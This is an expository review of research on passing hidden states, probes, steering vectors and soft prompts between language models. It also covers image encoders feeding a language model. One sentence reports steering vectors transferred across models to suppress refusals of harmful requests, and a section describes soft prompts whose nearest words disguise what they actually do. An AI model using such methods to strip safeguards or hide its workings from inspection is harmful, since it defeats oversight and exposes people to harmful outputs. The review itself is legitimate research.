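A language model can sometimes continue from another model's hidden states, but published results range from nearly normal prediction to complete failure. They vary partly because "continue" covers several different operations. The sender may supply the states at every token position or only at the last, and the receiver may have many layers left to run or none.

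Four studies cover most of this range. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined models from the same family partway through their layers. Gorbett and Jana sent final hidden states to another model's output head, the matrix that turns a final state into a score for each possible next token. Zhang and Xin (2026) reported the clearest failure in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. Kim, Mun and Han (2026) reported the most favourable figures in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, using a common format for exchanging states that they called the Universal Activation Bus.

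| | Chen and colleagues | Gorbett and Jana | Zhang and Xin | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 pairs, each within a family | 34 pairs, within and across families | 1 pair within a family | 5 models that passed a compatibility test |
| Depth of the join | Middle, or three quarters up | Final state | Two thirds up | Middle |
| Positions the sender supplies | All | All | All | Last only |
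| Training target of the map | Receiver's raw states | Receiver's raw final states | Receiver's states rescaled to length 1 | Rescaled states of all the models |
| Measure | Loss on the next token | Ratings of generated text | Correct answers | Agreement with the receiver on the next token |
| Result | Loss 8% to 39% above the receiver's | 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10 for the best pairs | Fall from 8.8% to 0.3% | 72% to 88% |

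### Replacing the states at every position

Chen and colleagues used pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so their states line up position by position. They trained an affine map in each direction by direct matching, with an extra term that pushed each map toward being the inverse of the other. The sender's lower layers then processed ordinary web text, and the receiver's upper layers predicted each next token from the mapped states.

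| Sender | Receiver | Sender's own loss | Receiver's own loss | Hybrid's loss | Rise over the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia-160M | Pythia-70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
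| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8.3% |

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a rise from 2.36 to 3.28 means that the geometric mean of this probability fell by a factor of about 2.5. In the opposite direction, from Gemma-2-9B to 2B, it fell by a factor of about 1.2.

No hybrid did better than the weaker of its two intact models. Bansal and colleagues had found that a better sender could improve a weaker image classifier, but they trained their stitches on the classification task. Chen and colleagues chose direct matching to save computation, so training the map on next-token prediction might lower the penalty.

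They also mapped the 9B model's states into the 2B model's narrower space and back before letting the 9B model continue, which raised its loss by only 13%. The smaller vectors can therefore hold most of what the 9B model needs. Most of the 39% penalty must come from what the 2B model had computed, or from the 2B model encoding it in a way that an affine map could not convert.

Zhang and Xin tested whether a hybrid of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M could answer questions. They gave both models the same short texts, each with a question that required several reasoning steps. A linear map translated the smaller model's hidden states, which then replaced the larger model's at every position. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected word or phrase.

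| States from which the receiver continued | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Its own, without intervention | 8.8% |
| Its own, reinserted by the same code | 8.8% |
| Its own plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| A blend of its own and the translated states | 4.9% |
| Translated states | 0.3% |
| Translated states rescaled to the normal length | 0.8% |
| Translated states from other questions | 0.5% |
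| Random vectors of the normal length | 0.0% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |

Reinserting the receiver's own states changed nothing, so the insertion code was not the problem. The translated vectors were far too short, averaging 0.85 in length compared with the receiver's usual 68.70, because the map was trained on states rescaled to length 1. Correcting the length added only about two correct answers out of 396 questions, so the vectors' directions must have been wrong too.

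The other controls are less informative. Translations of the right question scored about the same as translations of other questions, but both scores were near zero, so the comparison can't show whether the translations carried any information about the question. Adding a translated vector produced a small gain that could be due to chance. The receiver answered only 35 of the 396 questions without help, and the sender was a smaller model working from the same text, so it had little to add. Although the experiment is good evidence that replacing states did damage, it is weak evidence that exchanging states could never help.

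These results may also conflict less with Chen and colleagues' than they seem to. In their smaller-to-larger Pythia hybrid, the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.3, even though the text before each token was always correct. In free generation, the model must also continue from its own mistakes, so a drop of that size could easily reduce an accuracy of 8.8% to zero.

### Why a cosine of 0.97 can mislead

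Zhang and Xin's translated states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the receiver's own. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A large shared mean can push this score close to 1 even for states with opposite meanings. Suppose a receiver has only two states, (10, 1) for "yes" and (10, −1) for "no". Their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. A map that ignores its input and always outputs (10, 0) has an even higher cosine of 0.995 with both states, although its output doesn't distinguish "yes" from "no". Subtracting the mean, (10, 0), turns the two states into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

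More generally, let m be the mean state and s² the average squared distance of states from it. The cosine between the states for two unrelated inputs is then roughly

‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²)

If the mean state is five times as long as the typical deviation from it, the states for two unrelated inputs will have a cosine of about 25/26, or 0.96. A cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for mismatched inputs, which Zhang and Xin do not report. Kim and colleagues report it for a test in which a natural language autoencoder rebuilt Qwen2.5-7B's states from descriptions of other models' translated states. The rebuilt states had a cosine of 0.82 to 0.85 with the state for the right input and about 0.33 with the state for a different one.

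In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) averaged language models' states over the tokens of short phrases and found a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 between nearly any two averages, even for randomly chosen pairs. The state at the first token position was so large that it dominated the average, so Cárdenas Piepereit left that position out.

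A shared mean probably doesn't explain all of Zhang and Xin's score. Their map explained 88% of the variance in the receiver's rescaled states, which a constant output could not do if they measured variance around the mean. But explained variance, like CKA, can miss small components that the receiver depends on.

Kim and colleagues reduce both problems by normalising the states before training. For each model, they subtract the mean, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and then whiten the states, rescaling them so that they vary about equally in every direction. An error in a small component then counts about as much in training as an error in a large one. Before a translated state enters the receiver, they reverse these steps to restore the usual mean and scale.

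### Replacing only the last position

The Universal Activation Bus gives each model an encoder, which converts its mid-layer states into a shared space of 3,072 dimensions, and a decoder, which converts them back. These adapters are linear, but all the models also share two small nonlinear networks. Five models need five pairs of adapters, whereas stitching every pair of models directly in each direction would require twenty maps.

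Kim and colleagues trained the system on about 1.4 million text positions with three objectives:

- A model's state should survive the trip into the shared space and back.
- One model's state should be convertible into another's for the same text.
- Shared states for the same text should lie closer together than those for different texts.

The first four models in this stage were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. OLMo-2-7B was then added by training only its own adapters, with everything else frozen. In a search of 3,600 text positions, the shared state closest to another model's came from the same text more than 99% of the time.

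To test whether a receiver could use the translated states, the sender's translated state was inserted halfway up the receiver for 1,000 passages per pair. The combined model chose the same next token as the intact receiver 72% to 88% of the time, while the two intact models agreed 59% to 67% of the time. The loss changed by −0.02 to +0.07 for four of the receivers. It rose by 0.27 to 0.38 for OLMo-2-7B, perhaps because that model's states have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has fewer.

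The sender supplied only the state at the last position. At every earlier position, the receiver kept the states it had computed from the same passage, and its upper layers could attend to them as usual. It therefore had nearly all of its own mid-layer states, whereas the receivers in the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Zhang and Xin had none.

The last state does matter. In a related test, replacing a model's mid-layer state with zeros raised its loss by 4.5 to 8.7. But a zero vector is out of distribution, so some of that increase may not be due to missing information. A better control would insert the translated state of a different passage, as Zhang and Xin did. Kim and colleagues do not report this control for next-token prediction, so it is unclear how much of the agreement depends on the translation and how much on the receiver's own processing of the passage.

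When Kim and colleagues passed a Llama hidden state into Qwen after a prompt about the model's identity, the hybrid continued "I am Qwen". They take such cases as evidence that the receiver controls the output. But Qwen had itself processed the prompt, so the example is weak evidence of what the Llama state contained.

Cárdenas Piepereit removed this help by giving the receiver only the prompt "Answer:" and replacing its last state with a translated one from a model that had processed a question. When Qwen2-0.5B supplied the state and Phi-3-mini continued, the output was closest to the right question, out of 20 candidates, in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the state came from a different question. Even in the successful trials, the output was only loosely related to the question. For example, after receiving the state for a question about the square of 9, the receiver wrote about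 the area of a triangle. Two pairs with Mistral-7B as the receiver showed no effect, although the translation alone had picked out the right state 45% to 50% of the time. One mid-layer vector may sometimes convey the topic of a question but not the question itself, though the evidence is weak because only one pair of models showed an effect, in a test of 30 trials.

### Borrowing only the output head

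In Gorbett and Jana's experiments, the sender runs all its layers and the receiver contributes only its output head. The map and the head together are another affine readout of the sender's final state, as with the last join in the bird-song experiment. The hybrid's ability should therefore follow the sender's, and it did on 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Sender | Output head from | Sender alone | Head's own model | Hybrid |
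|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-270M | Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 70% | 21% |

Gorbett and Jana describe this as better transfer from strong models to weak ones. The table also fits a simpler description, in which the combined model's accuracy comes from the sender and the exchange reduces it somewhat.

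Generating free text is harder because the hybrid has to keep choosing tokens. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps on 4,000 examples and had two other language models rate the responses to 100 instructions. The best pairs scored 3.9 to 4.7 out of 10, while the larger intact models scored about 6.5 to 7. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the ratings correlated at 0.898 with how often the two tokenizers split text the same way.

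Tokenizers should matter at this point because a model's final state mainly encodes its prediction of the next token. If the sender is about to produce a word as one token and the receiver's tokenizer would split it in two, the state encodes a prediction of the whole word, but the receiver's output head has to predict only the first piece.

Tokenizer overlap can't be the whole explanation, however. Mistral-Nemo's states scored 4.13 through Qwen2.5-14B's head, but the reverse join scored 1.86, although the overlap is the same in both directions. Senders below 2 billion parameters failed even with identical tokenizers. Llama-3.2-1B's states scored 1.83 through Llama-3-8B's head. Gemma-3-270M scored 3.40 by itself but only about 1 through the heads of larger Gemma models, so its own weakness doesn't fully explain the failure.

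Gorbett and Jana also repeated the MMLU test with states from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up, and accuracy was zero each time. They appear to have sent the mapped states to the output head without running the receiver's remaining layers. An output head can't be expected to work on mid-layer states, because the later layers haven't turned them into a prediction. So these results aren't evidence against joining models in the middle, which Chen and colleagues did with moderate losses.

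### Which models are compatible?

Kim and colleagues' high agreement also reflects their choice of models. Before training the Bus, they fitted a linear map between each of nine candidate models and Llama-3.2-3B. They then checked how often, out of 4,096 states, the one closest to a mapped state came from the same text. Four candidates scored between 98.6% and 99.6%, and the other five between 0.1% and 4.7%. The models split into the same two groups when Qwen was the reference model. The five rejected models were Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B.

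Even for the accepted models, the linear maps explained only 35% to 44% of the variance in the target states. Finding the right text among 4,096 requires much less precision than reproducing a state, so near-perfect retrieval doesn't mean a translation is accurate. The Bus adds nonlinear networks and far more training, which may be why its translations work better than one would expect from the linear maps.

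The accepted models come from different companies and use different tokenizers, so Kim and colleagues compared states only where the tokenizers end a token at the same point in the text. A shared tokenizer therefore seems to matter less in the middle of a network, where the state represents the text so far, than at the end, where it represents a particular next token.

Compatibility at one depth does not reliably predict compatibility at another. Apertus-8B had the lowest score in Kim and colleagues' mid-layer test, but Gorbett and Jana got some of their better text by sending hidden states to the output head of a version of the same model. Gemma models, however, did badly with models from other families in both studies.

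### Moving probes and steering vectors

Researchers can transfer a tool, such as a probe, from one model's states to another's without running either model on the other's states. A probe depends only on the direction it uses to detect a fact. When Chen and colleagues mapped Pythia-160M's states into Pythia-70M's space, a probe trained on the smaller model was about as accurate on the mapped states as one trained directly on the larger model, averaged over eight classification tasks.

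Kim and colleagues trained one probe for each of nine distinctions on the shared states of their four original models. These probes had an average AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes trained on each model separately. On OLMo-2-7B, which was not used in training, the average was 0.959. Several of the distinctions were very easy, though. The toxic examples came from online comments and the non-toxic ones from news articles, so a probe could score almost perfectly by detecting the source. For sentiment and emotion, where both classes came from the same dataset, scores on the original models ranged from 0.81 to 0.96.

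Predicting when a model will answer a trivia question wrongly is a harder test, because it depends on what that model knows. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) transferred probes for these errors among seven models. Their method beat every alternative they tried, but its average AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.69.

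Steering changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its hidden states along a chosen direction, called a steering vector. Chen and colleagues computed one for each of 20 languages from the difference between a model's average states on text in that language and on English text. They used the vectors to make Gemma models answer English prompts in those languages. The table gives the share of responses in the intended language for six of the languages.

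| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Finnish | 40% | 6% | 17% | 1% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Transfer worked best for languages that are common in web text, which Chen and colleagues had used to train the maps. The French result for the 9B model shows that a model's own vector is not always the best available. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the maps had never been trained on the special tokens that mark turns in a chat.

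A translation between models doesn't have to be as good for steering as for running a model on the translated states, because in steering the receiving model keeps its own states and only changes them in one direction. Sudakov and colleagues also make use of this difference. They map a model's state into the space of the model the steering vector was built for, apply the vector there, and map only the resulting change back. This suppressed refusals of harmful requests better than the other transfer methods did on all three sets of requests they tested.

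### Training the link for the receiver's use

Zhang and Xin conclude that useful exchange probably requires training the link on how well the receiver can use the result. Sudakov and colleagues instead match states with a more flexible map. Their many-to-many layer map builds each layer of the receiver from a weighted mixture of all the sender's layers, with weights that depend on the input. They trained it to reproduce the receiver's states at the last token of each prompt, using about 1,000 conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of models.

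Each receiver layer drew on a band of neighbouring sender layers, and restricting it to a single layer made the match worse. This suggests that ordinary stitches, which join one layer to one other, leave out useful information. But a better match improved predictions only slightly. Compared with the best alternative, the new maps improved the rate of finding the right state by 9 to 12 percentage points, while overlap between the five most likely next tokens rose by only 0.005 to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1.

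In *BridgeKV*, Behnam, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) did train the link on the receiver's predictions. They translated the key-value cache, the vectors that each layer stores for every earlier token so that attention can use them later. A large model processes the prompt, and a small model from the same family writes the answer from the translated cache. The small model never processes the prompt, so it can't use its own states for the prompt, as the receivers on the Bus could.

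For each layer of the small model, BridgeKV combines the caches of neighbouring layers in the large model, usually three. It then applies a linear map with a small nonlinear correction. Keys contain a rotation that encodes their position in the text, so BridgeKV removes the large model's rotation first and applies the small model's afterwards.

The link starts as a least-squares fit to the small model's own cache. It is then trained both to match that cache and to bring the small model's next-token probabilities closer to the large model's. Matching the cache alone could at best reproduce the small model's usual performance, but the second objective can help the small model use information that the large model extracted from the prompt.

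Behnam and colleagues tested six pairs of Llama or Qwen models on five question-answering and summarising datasets, after fine-tuning both models in each pair on each task. In all 30 combinations, the small model scored higher with the translated cache than when it processed the prompt itself, with relative gains of 0.2% to 8.4%. In the best case, the link closed 80% of the gap between the small and large models. The hybrid took 3.0 seconds to produce an answer that took the 8B Llama model 8.8 seconds.

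In 18 of the 30 combinations, the small model was trained further along with the link, so part of the gain may come from that training. In the other 12, the small model stayed frozen while the link was trained, and it still improved every time. These 12 cases are the best evidence in this group of studies that a frozen language model can benefit from another's internal states.

The link itself is large, though. Between the 8B and 1B Llama models, it has 118 million trained parameters, equal to about 12% of the small model's parameters outside its token embeddings. It is also trained on the same task used for testing, so some of the gain could come from the link learning the task. Behnam and colleagues address this by comparing the linked models with a small model fine-tuned using the same number of trainable parameters.

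Behnam and colleagues describe earlier translators that aim to reproduce the receiver's own cache or predictions, which saves the receiver from processing the prompt but is not meant to improve its answers. They also discuss Cache-to-Cache, which merges the sender's cache with the receiver's so that the models can communicate without text. Both models must process the whole prompt, so a gain from this method shows that the sender's states add something to the receiver's own, but not that they could replace them.

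## What do learned soft prompts show about the vectors a frozen model accepts?

The translated states in the last section all came from a sender, but researchers can also search directly for input vectors that make a frozen language model behave in a chosen way. A language model normally first looks up a fixed vector, the word embedding, for each input token. A soft prompt is one or more vectors that the model receives in place of word embeddings and that match no actual word.

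### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced prompt tuning, a simple way to find soft prompts, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. The method has five steps.

1. Look up the word embeddings of the input text.
2. Place some new vectors of the same length in front of them. The new vectors can start as random numbers or as copies of real word embeddings.
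3. Run the frozen model on the whole sequence and record the probability it gives to the correct answer.
4. Backpropagate through the frozen model to find out how each number in the new vectors affects that probability, and adjust those numbers to raise it.
5. Repeat with other examples of the same task. Lester and colleagues used 30,000 batches of 32 examples.

If P stands for the new vectors, x for an input text and y for the correct answer, training looks for the P that minimises the average of

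−log p(y | P, x)

Learning a soft prompt is task-loss matching without a sender or a stitch. The vectors are trained only to improve the receiver's answers, and nothing keeps them close to the embeddings of real words.

Lester and colleagues tested soft prompts of 100 vectors on T5, a family of Google language models in five sizes, using eight tests of English understanding. The largest model, with 11 billion weights, did as well with a soft prompt as it did with all its weights retrained. Its prompt for each task contained only 409,600 numbers. Even a single vector gave strong results with this model, while most of the smaller models needed more.

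A soft prompt can't get every behaviour out of every model. T5 was originally trained to fill gaps marked by special tokens, so it had never learned to continue ordinary text. After only this training, just two of the five model sizes worked well with soft prompts, and on many tasks the middle sizes never produced a valid answer. All five sizes became reliable after some extra training on continuing ordinary text.

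### Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

The obvious way to interpret a soft prompt is to replace each vector with the word whose embedding is most similar. When Lester and colleagues tried this, the five words nearest to a vector were usually related, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The words nearest to random vectors didn't form such clusters. Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, often had "science" and "technology" among their nearest words. But the sequence of nearest words didn't form readable instructions.

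Some of these words were also there before training. When Lester and colleagues started a vector from the embedding of a possible answer, that answer often remained among its nearest words. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, measured this effect in larger prompts of 256 vectors, trained to make a model imitate a version of itself further trained by reinforcement learning. In six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest word after training, so the nearest word in these prompts mostly reflects where training began. In five of the six, the vectors had nevertheless moved far from that token, to a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine near 0, so 0.3 can be enough to make a word the nearest one.

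Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues argued in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (2023) that comparing soft prompts with words is misleading. They found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so the word nearest to a soft prompt may still be far away and tell us little about it.

Vectors close to real words can mislead too. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out to find soft prompts that solve one task while their nearest words spell out an unrelated text. They added a term to the usual loss:

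loss on the task + γ × ‖P − E‖² / L

Here E contains the embeddings of the unrelated text, L is its length in tokens, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards that text. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights, and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length from the same starting point without the extra term.

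| Task | Accuracy without the extra term | Accuracy with it | Overlap of nearest words with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94% |
| Topic of a news story | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97% |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 90.5% | 89.2% | 96% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86% |

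Accuracy fell by a relative 2% or less on the first four tasks and 2.3% on the last. In one case, the words nearest to the prompt were a line of code that limits a number to a given range, but the prompt still gave 50.5% accuracy at grading film reviews. Prompts that had to stay close to a correct description of their task did no better than prompts close to irrelevant text, and both lost about 1.5% on average.

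For example, suppose a model has only two words, "hot" with the embedding (1, 0) and "cold" with the embedding (−1, 0). The nearest word to any vector with a positive first number is "hot", whatever its second number is. In ordinary text the second number is always 0, so training never determines what the model does with other values. If the first layer gives that number any weight, (1, 4) and (1, −4) can push the output in opposite directions, even though "hot" is the nearest word to both.

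Real vocabularies leave less empty space around each word, but a real prompt also has many more numbers to adjust. A 14-token prompt in GPT-2 Large has 17,920, and small changes to all of them can add up to a large effect, as they do in adversarial images.

Khashabi and colleagues expected deeper models to be easier to mislead, because more layers can turn a small difference in the input into a large one in the output. On the two-way film review task, requiring the soft prompt to match an unrelated text lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and by 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. The trend fits their explanation, but the differences are small and come from one easy task.

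The experiment shows that misleading prompts exist, but not how often ordinary training produces them, because the search started at the unrelated text and training penalised any move away from it. Zhang and colleagues found starting tokens in ordinary soft prompts too, which suggests that the problem doesn't depend on the penalty. In both cases a frozen model responds reliably to vectors it never received in its own training, and the words nearest to those vectors are a poor guide to their effect.

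### How much text can one vector hold?

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested whether one vector could carry a whole passage, whereas a soft prompt for sentiment only has to convey a task. They placed a trainable vector in front of the passage and trained it to make the frozen model predict each token correctly. They counted a passage length as successful if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. They repeated the test with random lists of words, which a model can't predict from its knowledge of language.

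| Model | Longest book passage | Longest list of random words | Information gained, book passage | Information gained, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 396 bits | 501 bits |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,120 bits | 2,265 bits |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens | 3,292 bits | 3,383 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 bits | 4,541 bits |

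The information gained is how much the vector reduces the model's total uncertainty about the text. In the Llama models, it is nearly the same for books and random words. The limit therefore depends on how hard the text is to predict, not on its length, because the vector only has to supply what the model couldn't predict without it.

Fitting 1,568 tokens in one vector is less extreme than it sounds, because a vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is more storage than the passage itself takes up. It is more surprising that a model trained to receive one token per vector can recover so many tokens from one, and that gradient descent can find the right vector.

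Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier text. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) examined vectors that reached about 99% accuracy by this measure and found that the remaining errors were concentrated in the first two tokens. Yet when Llama-3.1-8B generated the passage from the vector alone, it went wrong immediately and reproduced only 0.4% of the text.

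Their alternative trains the vector to produce the first token, then continues from the same vector until it produces the first two, and so on, stopping when they can no longer get every token right. With Llama-3.1-8B this reached 1,438 tokens on average, all correct under teacher forcing, but the model reproduced only about 68% of the text when writing freely. The right token often scored so close to the runner-up that tiny numerical differences between the two ways of running the model could reverse their order. Requiring a clear lead, and concentrating training on tokens that lacked one, let the model reproduce all of the text when writing freely but cut the average length to 700 tokens.

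### Many vectors, one response

Very different vectors can make a frozen model reproduce the same passage. Kuratov and colleagues took 64-token passages from government reports and, for each one, trained vectors from different random starting points until the model reproduced the passage without errors. Two vectors for the same passage almost never had a cosine similarity above 0.8, and many were no more alike than vectors for different passages. On every line they examined between two successful vectors for the same passage, there were points where the model made mistakes.

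Tarasov and colleagues got a similar result with the same starting vector by varying only the size of the training steps. The vectors that reached perfect accuracy on the same text were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far from each other as they were, on average, from their starting point. They had moved in nearly unrelated directions, with cosines between 0.04 and 0.24.

As with the second XOR stitch, very different vectors can lead a receiver to the same answer, which with soft prompts may be several hundred tokens long. The text a vector produces therefore reveals little about where the vector lies, and a large distance between two vectors doesn't mean the model will treat them differently.

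Tarasov and colleagues also replaced all the transformer layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random ones, keeping its word embeddings and output head. The crammed vector could still carry 148 tokens on average, compared with 335 in the intact model. Random layers have learned nothing about what any vector means, so a receiver can respond precisely to a vector without having learned a meaning for it. This resembles the untrained-sender control in stitching, except that here the receiver is mostly untrained.

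### What cramming does to the model's other abilities

A crammed vector contains a great deal of information about its passage, since the model can recite even random words from it, but the model may not be able to use that information for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues put a crammed vector in front of the original text in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four continuations. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% (guessing would give 25%), even though the model still had the full text.

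They then gave four models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, each preceded by five worked examples.

| Model | No added vector | Random vector | Vector trained on the examples | Vector trained on the examples and the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 63% | 48% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58% | 59% | 56% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 28% | 27% | 21% | 5% |

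The random vector is the most useful control because it is as foreign to the model as the crammed ones. It did little harm except in SmolLM2, where it did almost as much damage as the vector trained on the examples, so unfamiliarity alone does not usually disrupt a model. The zeros in the last column need some caution because training had rewarded those vectors for making the model recite the prompt, which keeps it from answering the question. Three of the models gave no valid answer to any question.

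To find out how the crammed vectors work, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to them at chosen layers. Blocking the first several layers destroyed the recitation and brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, and the same was true of Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The vector therefore causes both the recitation and the damage through the same early layers. Up to 60% of the attention at some middle layers went to the vector, which suggested that it caused harm by drawing attention away from the text, but blocking the individual late layers with the most attention to it changed almost nothing.

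Tarasov and colleagues conclude that cramming steers the model in a brittle way and doesn't give it a meaning it can use flexibly, and the loss of ability supports this. Their stronger suggestion, that such methods can encode "nothing transferable", goes further than the evidence, because they trained the vectors only for recitation. A vector trained for both recitation and answering questions might do better. Their results show that recitation alone, even when perfect, isn't evidence of understanding. In terms of the five relations between sender and receiver, the passage is decodable from the vector, but the model can't use it for other tasks.

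### Can a soft prompt be put into words?

Although a soft prompt's nearest words fail to describe it, another method might succeed. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024), Ramati, Gottesman and Geva let the model process the soft prompt before asking for a description. Their method, InSPEcT, is a variant of Patchscopes, a general technique for getting a model to describe hidden states. It copies the hidden states that the soft prompt produces into a second run, in which the model is prompted to describe the task. The descriptions were often accurate, and became more so as the soft prompts got better at their tasks. A more detailed version revealed biased features in some soft prompts, and these were associated with biased predictions.

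InSPEcT has an advantage over looking up the vectors' nearest words because it uses the layers that turn the vectors into behaviour. Two prompts with the same nearest words can produce different hidden states a few layers later. But naming a task is an easy test. "Classify the sentiment" would correctly describe a soft prompt that sorts film reviews, while omitting any detailed information the prompt may contain about which words to weigh and which labels to prefer.

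A soft-to-hard translator from 2026 turns soft prompts into text descriptions that keep 32% of the original performance. The other 68% could come from content the translator failed to find, or from an effect that no wording would have on the model.

Zhang and colleagues trained a soft prompt whose effect seems hard to produce with words. It made a 20-billion-weight model imitate a version of itself trained on mathematics. On 100 held-out problems, the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence. It mainly raised the probability of tokens such as "?", "But" and "Check", and lowered that of "So" and "Thus", so the model more often questioned an intermediate result before moving on. Yet written instructions telling the model to check and verify its work closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

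The prompt also had most of its effect while the model was writing. When only the answer tokens could attend to it, 80% of the improvement remained, compared with 33% when only the input tokens could. This suggests that it didn't act mainly by changing how the model read the question. Zhang and colleagues generalize too far from one prompt and the instructions they happened to try when they conclude that a soft prompt doesn't learn a message that can be put into words. "Check your intermediate results" is a fair description of what the prompt does, even though it fails as a replacement. A description can be true without having the same effect as the vector it describes, so performance after translation is a strict test of whether the words can replace the vector, but it doesn't reliably show whether they describe it correctly.

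How far these results apply to another network's states depends on how the vectors were produced. Gradient descent optimized each soft prompt to produce a particular output, and it could adjust thousands of numbers to exploit any quirk of the receiver. The random vectors in the MMLU test were not optimized, and they had little effect on the models' answers. Training an adapter on the receiver's output, for example to turn images or speech into soft prompts, also rewards exploiting quirks. But the adapter has to compute vectors for new inputs, and those vectors are not individually optimized. If the receiver then gives correct and specific answers about those inputs, the vectors must carry information about them, although the words nearest to the vectors may not describe that information.

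## Can the states of an image or speech model be turned into usable soft prompts?

An encoder is a network that turns photographs or sound into hidden states. If a stitch can convert those states into soft prompts, the encoder can act as the sender to a language model. The receiver's task is harder here than when two image classifiers are stitched together, because a language model trained only on text has never processed an image, and it has to write a sentence instead of picking one of ten labels.

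### One linear layer from images to text

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested the simplest version of this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. Their method, LiMBeR, trains only a single linear layer. Earlier systems such as Frozen and MAGMA (both 2021) also fed images to a language model as soft prompts, but they trained the image encoder too, and MAGMA added trained modules inside the language model.

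1. A frozen encoder turns the image into a set of vectors. The version of CLIP that they used gives a 12-by-12 grid, or 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers each.
2. The linear layer turns each vector into 4,096 numbers, the length of a word embedding in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.
3. Frozen GPT-J takes in these vectors as a soft prompt and predicts the caption that came with the image.
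4. Backpropagation through GPT-J shows how to adjust the linear layer to make that caption more probable.

This is task-loss matching with the join at the receiver's input. For CLIP, the matrix has about 12.6 million entries and was trained on about 3 million captioned images.

Merullo and colleagues chose image encoders that differed in how much language their training involved. BEIT learned to fill in hidden patches of images, without labels. NFRN50 learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. CLIP learned to match images with written captions. Encoders with random weights served as controls. The caption score below, CIDEr-D, rewards captions for using the informative words that people used to describe the same photographs. The last column gives accuracy on questions about images after four worked examples.

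| Encoder | Vectors per image | Caption score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text of the question only) | 0 | – | 37.0% |
| NFRN50, untrained | 2 | 4.8 | 37.4% |
| BEIT, untrained | 196 | 5.2 | – |
| BEIT | 196 | 22.3 | 31.7% |
| NFRN50 | 2 | 36.2 | 39.2% |
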